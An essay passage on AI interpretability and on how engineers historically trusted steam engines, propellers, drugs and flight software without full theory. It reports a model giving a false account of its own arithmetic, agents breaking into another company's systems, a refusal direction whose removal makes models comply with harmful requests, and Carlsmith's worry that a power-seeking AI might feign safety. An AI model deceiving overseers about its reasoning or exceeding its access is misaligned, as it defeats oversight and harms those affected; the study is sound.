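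A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns without knowing them in advance. It takes the original network's activations *x* and calculates a strength *f*ᵢ, which can't be negative, for each of a large number of candidate features. It then multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training reduces

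‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, training would not favour simpler answers. In the example, strengths of 0, 2 and 0 for the three topics reproduce (−1, 1.74), but so do strengths of 1, 3 and 1. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the first, in which the text is only about cooking, has the lower penalty. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

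In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a team at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A rater who didn't know which was which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. When the researchers switched a feature on, the model's output changed as they expected.

However, the researchers choose how many features to look for. A small number gives broad topics, and a large number divides them into narrower ones. Biologists counted the worm's 302 neurons rather than choosing the number. If a mechanistic explanation has to name the parts a system really uses, as Craver required, it is a little worrying that the list of parts depends on the researchers' choice.

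### Following a path from question to answer

A list of features still isn't a mechanism, because it leaves out how they work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing this, in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a single prompt, it works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers train a set of features, 30 million in all for Haiku, to stand in for the model's neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to reproduce what the neurons there and in later layers would have added.
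2. They run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the stand-in gets something wrong, they add a correction, so that its output matches the original exactly.
3. They copy the original model's attention pattern, which sets how much each earlier word affects the current one, and hold it fixed. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product of the first feature's strength and the weight of the connection between them.
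4. Starting from the answer, they draw a graph of these influences back to the words of the prompt, remove the weak ones and group similar features together.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph implies.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it works out the state before answering.

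The method also revealed that a model had given a false account of its own calculation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate that the answer was in the low 90s and another to work out that it ended in 5. It didn't look up a stored answer, or add digit by digit and carry the one. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. They could compare this explanation with the calculation itself, whereas Young and Gema and colleagues had to infer from changes in a model's answers that its stated reasons were incomplete.

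Anthropic's team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs captured only part of what the model did. Without the corrections, the stand-in chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, so the corrections hide much that nobody has explained. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on "Dallas" rather than another word. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

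Each graph also explains one answer to one prompt. The Dallas graph explains that answer much better than a score for each word's influence would, but it doesn't establish how the model finds capitals in general, let alone that the model will never do something dangerous.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on single neurons too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. He earlier helped Olah collect the original evidence for superposition, which he now thinks they misread.

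His best evidence comes from InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that engineers introduced for other reasons. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the problem, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

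He then studied Qwen3-32B, a language model anyone can download. He counted each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits, about 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure.

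That leap comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a different idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic, but Cammarata treats the later responses as offshoots of the first. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds and are only a rough guide.

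According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. That may be right, but a clever reader can find a connection between almost any two things. A description is useful if it predicts what else the neuron will respond to, and his colleagues have tested this.

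Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A separate model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons, which made the model's predictions worse. Replacing the missing activations with ones guessed from the descriptions undid 73% of the damage that could in principle be undone. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion text fragments. These results are hard to dismiss as wishful reading, although the descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

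They also found that most neurons hardly matter at any given moment. This model sends each fragment of text through a few of its many blocks of neurons, and keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised its loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number to keep rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons, so explaining one of its answers means accounting for far more of them.

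A 2.9% average rise in loss can also include much larger rises on a few fragments of text. A language model's loss on each fragment is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. If the average loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058. Spread evenly, that would lower each of these probabilities by about 6%, which hardly matters. If it all fell on one fragment in a hundred, the loss there would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct fragment would fall by a factor of about 330. The average would be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a safety regulator.

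The essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to Newsroom America. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reported his complaint that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

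In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would instead choose particular safety problems and measure whether examining a network's internals helped to solve them.

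Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's workings anyone can explain. One can know what every part does without knowing how the parts work together, as with the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

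The poles that are not understood are also numerous. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% of them is between 65,000 and 130,000. If 3% of poles are not understood and are scattered at random, a path through 50 poles would avoid all of them only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22).

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the original purpose of the research, which was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had expected. A test against random text says little about such situations. The Colorado neuron's second use would barely affect its score in most collections of text, but it would matter a great deal to somebody asking about tornadoes.

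### Explanations that look right

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit from InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog-detecting neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing information about cars in those neurons for later layers to recover, and the circuit became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". The connections were real, but the researchers had assumed their purpose without checking that any later part of the network used them that way.

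Researchers usually check an explanation by interfering with the network. Suppose a researcher can tell from a pattern in the activations of a bank's network whether a loan applicant is married. She wants to test the explanation that the network uses marital status to decide on loans. The pattern could be a by-product of other facts, such as a joint account, and the later layers might not use it. So she erases the pattern and runs the same applications again. If the decisions stay the same, the explanation is probably wrong, however accurately she could read the pattern.

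An explanation can pass one such test and fail another. To find where a language model stored a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers disrupted the model and then restored its activations one layer at a time. This method pointed to certain middle layers, and editing the weights there made the model place the tower in another city, which looked like strong confirmation. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers often worked just as well, and that the method's results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

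Interventions can also hide what a part of a network does. Like brains, language models have spare circuits that can take over when one fails. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off one layer of a model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. Someone who saw the model give the same answer might wrongly conclude that the layer had been doing nothing. It is therefore good practice to predict the effects of several different interventions before trying them. Researchers can run these tests only because they have access to the network, so access has at least made it much easier to find out that an explanation is false.

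### Is there a short explanation to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is mostly a mistake. They say that complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to short mechanisms that a person could hold in mind, and they see little reason to expect large AI models to be different. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone can compress such a model enough for a person to understand it. They would rather work from the top down, studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, than study the small parts.

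One can reply that biologists also study very complex systems, and have made much of their progress by looking for mechanisms anyway. In sickle-cell disease, red blood cells bend out of shape and block small vessels. In the 1950s Vernon Ingram traced the disease to a change in one of the 146 amino acids in one of haemoglobin's protein chains. The disease has a short explanation even though the human body as a whole does not, and biologists would have missed it if they had assumed that every part of a complex system must be complex.

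Sickle-cell disease also shows the limits of this reply. A doctor who knows the mutation still can't predict how ill a particular patient will become, and regulators didn't approve the first gene-editing treatment until 2023. Sickle-cell disease is also a favourable case, because it comes from a mutation in a single gene. Thousands of genetic differences each affect a person's height slightly, and no short mechanism explains why one sister is taller than another.

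Some behaviours of AI models seem to have one main cause, like sickle-cell disease, and others many small ones, like height. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. In each, they found a single pattern of activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later researchers found further patterns that also affect refusal. Nobody could have known in advance that a behaviour so important to safety would have such a simple control. The discovery supports both sides, because the control was simple but the pattern spans many neurons, and Arditi's team found it without explaining any of them individually.

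Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no one will ever write a short explanation of a whole language model. That is a good reason not to demand one, but a much weaker reason not to look for the mechanism of a particular behaviour, because the only way to find out whether that behaviour has a short explanation is to look for one.

### A duty to look

At present the access argument supports a duty to examine networks, but not a general duty to explain them. A rule requiring companies to satisfactorily explain every answer from a language model they use would have ruled out Claude 3.5 Haiku on about three quarters of the prompts Anthropic tried. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That was a reasonable goal for a company, but it would have been odd for a regulator to treat it as already achieved.

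The duty to examine the network is still more than anyone asks of pilots. It could include searching for known warning signs, such as activations that reveal a harmful request, and testing any proposed explanation by intervening in the network. It could also require a company to report how often its methods failed. If the company publishes only the prompts it managed to explain, outsiders will greatly overestimate how well those methods work.

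Most of this duty falls on the companies, because they often have access that nobody else has. Goodfire studied models that anyone can download, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods would work on commercial models whose designs are secret. The public can therefore often inspect a network only in theory. If a company wants to rely on the fact that its network can be inspected, it has to inspect the network or let someone else do so.

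In a few areas it may already be fair to demand success. If a probe reliably detects a certain kind of dangerous request and takes little compute to run, a company that doesn't run it can't use the difficulty of understanding neural networks as an excuse. Reasonable demands will also change as the methods improve. Nobody blamed a doctor in 1960 for missing a brain tumour that only an MRI scan would have shown, but a hospital that has a scanner today and doesn't use it may well be negligent.

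## Have engineers usually understood what they built?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers were collecting tricks that worked without knowing why. He thought this was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that influence health care or public debate.

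Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". If he was right, people who want a neural network explained before anyone uses it are asking for something that engineers could have provided for few earlier technologies.

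The two sides disagreed less than their insults suggest. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), on Benjamin Recht's blog, Rahimi and Recht explained that they wanted better experiments more than theorems, and didn't want to slow invention. LeCun agreed that understanding is good, but feared that insisting on it would drive people away from useful methods. He said this had happened before, when researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they couldn't prove that training would succeed.

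His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. The last two are weak, and the steam engine and the aeroplane are better. Radio came after the theory of electromagnetism, although it did come before information theory, as he pointed out. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts that Heinrich Hertz used the predictions of electromagnetic theory to transmit and receive radio waves in the 1880s. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

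### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Scientists worked out thermodynamics between the 1820s and the 1860s, but Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines since the early 1700s. In a Newcomen engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so the next steam to enter had to reheat it.

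John Smeaton and James Watt set out to improve this engine at about the same time. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) describes how Smeaton built an experimental engine at his home and ran 130 tests, changing one thing at a time, such as the valve timing or the type of coal. In 1772 he produced an engine 25% more efficient than any before it. Watt instead measured where the heat went. His own list of experiments, in the National Library of Scotland's *James Watt (1736-1819)*, includes how much water a pound of coal could evaporate and how much steam a small Newcomen engine used at each stroke. Each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because most of the steam went into reheating the metal. Watt therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Watt's engine was three times as efficient as Smeaton's, according to Masterton.

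LeCun wrote that criticizing machine-learning researchers for lacking a theory was like criticizing Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the French engineer who founded thermodynamics. The comparison is awkward for LeCun because Watt, who had no general theory of heat, improved the engine by finding out why the existing one wasted fuel. Rahimi and Recht were asking for that sort of work.

A wrong explanation could be worse than none. The engineer Arthur Woolf believed that steam at 30 pounds per square inch would expand to thirty times its volume before it fell to atmospheric pressure. If he meant 30 pounds above atmospheric pressure, the true figure is about three. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) reports that he made his high-pressure cylinder far too small, and that when the engine failed he looked for a leak in the pistons. After years of trial and error, he built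 an engine more efficient than Watt's.

Carnot showed in 1824 that the greatest possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form, the limit is

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Kostic (2025), in *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'*, puts the efficiency of engines in Carnot's day below 5%. Smeaton's method could find the best valve timing, but it couldn't reveal how much room for improvement remained, or that hotter steam would raise the limit.

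Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), says that safety devices failed to stop boiler explosions because engineers didn't understand what happened inside boilers, and that accident rates fell rapidly only after they did, well after 1850. Data from steamboats on America's western rivers suggest an earlier decline. The yearly figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) average 0.29 explosion deaths per million person-miles in the 1830s, 0.08 in the 1840s and 0.03 from 1853 to 1860.

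Langlois and colleagues give much of the credit to small improvements by boilermakers and crews. One was a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. Crews knew that low water and explosions went together but didn't know why. Science helped too, though slowly. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular belief that boilers burst because the water inside split into oxygen and explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and the findings didn't reach a wide audience until 1849. Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852.

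So people made boilers much safer before most of them understood how boilers worked. While they were learning, explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, by one historian's estimate. Traffic had grown so much that the figures imply about 256 more deaths on the western rivers in 1850 alone.

### Propellers by measurement

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when no theory of propellers was accurate enough for designers to rely on. From 1916 to 1926, the Stanford engineers William Durand and Everett Lesley worked largely without such a theory. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel, systematically varying features such as blade twist, along with the speed of the air and of rotation. Aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for years. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti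 later made this a central case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, arguing that systematic variation lets engineers get the numbers they need for a design even when no useful theory exists.

They did need a rule for applying results from small models to full-sized propellers. The important quantity is

*V* / (*nD*)

where *V* is the airspeed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. If two propellers have the same shape and the same value of this ratio, their blades meet the air at the same angles. A three-foot model turning at 4,000 revolutions per minute therefore corresponds to an eight-foot propeller turning at 1,500 in the same wind.

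Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, checked the rule by flying five full-sized propellers on an aircraft. The propellers produced 6% to 10% more thrust and absorbed 6% to 10% more power than expected, which a designer who knew of the discrepancies could allow for. Their efficiency was close to that of the models, because efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so the two discrepancies nearly cancelled out.

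Engineers also tested their theories. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls testing a new theory of supersonic wings in the late 1940s. Allen Puckett had calculated that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. When Vincenti's team put two such wings in a wind tunnel, the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag. They coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the air is turbulent, and found smooth flow over about a quarter of the higher-drag wing and three quarters of the other. Turbulence increases friction, which Puckett's theory ignored. A designer who relied on the theory alone would have chosen the worse wing, but without the theory the team might not have known what to test.

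### What took the place of theory

Engineers who lacked a theory used other protections, and some of these suit neural networks better than others.

One was a safety margin. Airliner designers must make the structure strong enough for 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. This works because load is a single quantity, and a beam that can hold fifteen tonnes can also hold ten. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the inputs to a neural network. An image classifier can recognize a picture of a bus but fail on a copy with changes too small for a person to see. Engineers can still put margins around a network, for instance by capping how much money it can transfer without a person's approval.

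Scale tests are partly available to AI companies. Taylor, as secretary of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, explained that aircraft makers relied on them so heavily because they had to avoid making many mistakes with a machine that risks people's lives. AI companies also experiment on small models first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes methods for choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one, although it acknowledges that people still discover most training methods by trial and error. These methods help predict how well training will go, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a large model will be able to do something dangerous that the small one can't do at all.

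Companies could deploy networks slowly, but they rarely do. Leveson wrote in 2004 that the average time from a basic technical discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 30 years in the early twentieth century to two or three. An AI company can release a new model to millions of people at once, so a fault can affect many of them before anyone has learned from the first cases.

Makers can also repair a network after it fails, by retraining it or adding restrictions. VandeHei and Allen report that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. A boilermaker who fitted a better pump could be fairly sure what he had changed, but retraining a network to correct one behaviour can alter others, and its makers have to test it again to find out.

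Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doubts that such substitutes would be enough for very capable AI. He argues that bridges, planes and rockets are reliable partly because engineers understand the physical principles and design each part accordingly, so they can predict what will happen in a wide range of conditions. People who find a network by training don't have this advantage. He admits that it is an empirical question how much safety has come from understanding and how much from experiment, and that case studies could help to answer it.

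Engineers improved steamboats and propellers a great deal with little theory, which counts somewhat against Carlsmith. But he also says that trial and error requires errors people can survive, and that a highly capable AI seeking power might not allow a second attempt. Such a system might also try to look safer than it is, unlike a plane. Cryptographers already deal with intelligent opponents, and Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before modern theory to alchemy. For centuries people trusted ciphers because they didn't know of anyone who had broken them, which was poor evidence of security because an enemy who had broken one could keep quiet about it.

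### Medicines without a known mechanism

Medicines are the clearest case of manufactured products that regulators approve without knowing how they work. US law requires a drug's maker to show that it is safe for its intended use and to provide substantial evidence of its effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which typically compare patients randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The maker must also control manufacturing quality and report side effects after the drug goes on sale. It may sell a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but must disclose that on the label.

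Drugs with no known target are rarer than people often think. In *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (2012), Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues started from the usual figures, that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts) and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict the missing targets, then searched the literature and found that other scientists had already identified most of them. Only 13 US-approved drugs still had no known target. Worldwide, the number fell from 352 to 44. A later survey by Santos and colleagues (2017) matched 1,578 US-approved drugs to 893 target molecules.

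However, knowing a drug's target is often only the start of explaining how it works. Within hours, common antidepressants block the protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, but patients usually take weeks to feel better, and nobody has fully explained the delay.

In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that mania came from a poison in the body, and injected guinea pigs with substances from patients' urine. He used a lithium compound because it dissolved well. The animals became placid, possibly because the lithium was making them ill, so he tried lithium on ten people with mania and reported remarkable improvements in 1949. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970. Researchers have since found several enzymes that it inhibits, but still disagree about which of these effects stabilizes mood. Doctors know much better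 which doses are dangerous. They usually aim for a blood concentration between about 0.6 and 1.2 millimoles per litre, and test patients' blood regularly because signs of poisoning commonly appear above 1.5.

Anaesthetists have worked without a full explanation since 1846, when William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. About 0.75% halothane in the lungs keeps half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts the skin, while for nitrous oxide the figure is 104%, which is possible only in a pressure chamber. Halothane is about 160 times as soluble in oil. Multiplying each dose, in atmospheres, by its solubility gives nearly the same number:

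- halothane: 0.0075 × 224 ≈ 1.7
- nitrous oxide: 1.04 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5

For decades scientists took this as evidence that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a protein at similar doses with no fat present, and most researchers now think anaesthetics work by acting on proteins. They know which receptors several anaesthetics act on, but not exactly how this makes a person unconscious.

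Surgery became much safer anyway. A 1954 study by Henry Beecher and Donald Todd attributed about one death in every 1,560 operations to anaesthesia. A US study covering 1999 to 2005 found about 8 such deaths per million surgical patients discharged from hospital. The two studies counted deaths differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but it was still large. Much of it came from better monitoring, training and equipment, such as devices that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood.

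People who defend opaque AI often cite these drugs, and the comparison does show that a society can rely on good trials when it doesn't know the mechanism. But scientists understand the lithium ion itself, just not the brain it acts on, which is an evolved system. Trials also work well because human bodies are fairly similar and change slowly, so results from a few thousand patients are a reasonable guide to what will happen to the next million. A company that tests a language model on a few thousand questions has less reason to assume that the next million will resemble them.

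### Machines that outgrow their designers

Engineers can understand every part of a system and still not understand the whole. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways designers didn't foresee and operators can't see, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought people should give up nuclear power.

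Leveson describes the same kind of accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should hold everything steady and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It kept the water at that low flow, as programmed, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air, even though no component had failed.

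Adding backup parts, the usual remedy, can make matters worse. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one went wrong. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the extra program that managed the two versions. She is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks engineers can prevent such accidents by designing controls over how components interact. MIT News reports her argument that checking each component separately, as engineers typically do, isn't enough.

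Power grids have also outgrown their designers' understanding. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Several power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and shut down, which pushed their load onto other lines. The operators didn't realize how serious this was because their alarm software had silently stopped working. Its maker, GE Energy, needed weeks to find the bug, which appeared only when two processes tried to change the same data at almost the same moment. The company said the software had previously run for more than three million hours in total without triggering it.

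Some engineers and scientists conclude that people should study such systems as biologists study organisms. Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, argues that nobody can fully plan the largest ones, and that engineers should let them evolve by trying out many small changes alongside the parts already working. In *Overcomplicated* (2016), Samuel Arbesman recommends collecting oddities such as software bugs and looking for patterns in them, as a field naturalist does with specimens. Ian Dobson and colleagues looked for patterns in North American blackouts and found that large ones were much more common than they would be if failures were independent. They suggested that growing demand keeps pushing the grid towards its limits while repairs after each blackout push it back. In their simulations, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent, an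 effect that engineers could not have discovered by inspecting a single component.

This is good advice, but large software differs from an organism in that people wrote it. GE's engineers found the bug because they could read the code, and someone had written every line of it for a reason. A power grid likewise has a diagram, and each transformer has a manual. The parts of a trained neural network come with no such explanation, so its makers have to study it as a naturalist studies an organism.

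### A frozen sensor and a confused crew

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, had to explain both technical and human failures.

The machine was a set of pitot probes, small tubes that face forwards and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At low speeds, the aircraft's speed is approximately

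*v* = √(2Δ*p* / ρ)

where Δ*p* is the difference between that pressure and the pressure of still air, and ρ is the density of the air. Ice crystals blocked the probes for less than a minute. If a blockage halves Δ*p*, the calculated speed falls by 29%, although the aircraft hasn't slowed down. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. The investigators could explain all of this from physics and the design.

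The co-pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, then fell for more than three minutes. The crew never showed that they had recognized the stall. The investigators explained the crew's actions by their training and circumstances, without examining anyone's neurons. They pointed out that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The captain was on his rest break, the alarms came as a shock, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft while making sense of a stream of messages. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so at one point it came back on when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

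Both explanations led to remedies. Airlines replaced the probes with a different model, and the BEA recommended more practice in manual flying and stall recovery. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes likewise had to consider both the system's design and what the pilots knew about it.

A weakness of explaining accidents by training and workload is that the choice of explanation may depend more on who is choosing than on the accident, as Leveson notes. Her example is the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The captain wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, typed "R" into the navigation computer and selected a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. It fits the facts to blame the captain for not checking, the airline for not warning him, the chart for listing Rozo as "R" when the computer didn't, or the lack of a world standard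 for naming beacons.

Investigators could explain a trained network's actions better than the BEA could explain the crew's. Like the BEA, they could ask what the training had left out. They could also rerun the network on the readings from the flight, changing one at a time, to find out which ones made it pull the nose up.

### Has any industry had to study its own products before?

VandeHei and Allen wrote in September 2026 that "never in the history of industry or inventions" had leading companies created entire divisions to understand what they had built and released. This is wrong as stated. General Electric, which had sold light bulbs since it was founded in 1892, opened a research laboratory in 1900. Irving Langmuir joined it in 1909 and investigated why the company's tungsten bulbs turned black inside. Many engineers blamed traces of gas and wanted a better vacuum. Langmuir found that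 even in a good vacuum, tungsten evaporated from the hot filament and settled on the glass. Filling the bulb with an inert gas slowed the evaporation, and General Electric was soon selling gas-filled bulbs. Drug companies also employ people to work out how medicines already on sale work.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. General Electric knew what a light bulb could do and wanted to know why it wore out, whereas AI companies often release a model without knowing everything it can do. They also have to check whether the model's account of its own reasoning is true. VandeHei and Allen quote Google DeepMind as saying that its interpretability tools are meant to help find discrepancies between that account and the model's actual reasoning.

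## What must be shown before critical software is trusted?

Engineers who had no theory of boilers or propellers could still test them, add a margin for error and learn from accidents. These methods work less well for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails because of design mistakes, which are triggered by particular combinations of events rather than by too much of something measurable like load. Engineers therefore can't protect software with the usual kind of safety margin.

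This question became pressing for airlines in 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service with computers between the pilots' controls and the moving parts of the wings and tail. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had certified the aircraft even though it could not fully verify the software, as its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted in a remark quoted in *Design for validation*.

### How long would a test have to last?

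The FAA's limit for the worst system failures, about one per billion flight hours, isn't too strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system just met this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Then

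probability of no failure in *t* hours = exp(−λ*t*)

An engineer who wants to claim that the rate is below λ has to run the program for so long that a program with rate λ would probably have failed. If she accepts a risk α of being fooled by a program that bad, she sets exp(−λ*t*) equal to α, which gives

*t* = −ln(α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If λ is one in a billion, she needs about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000.

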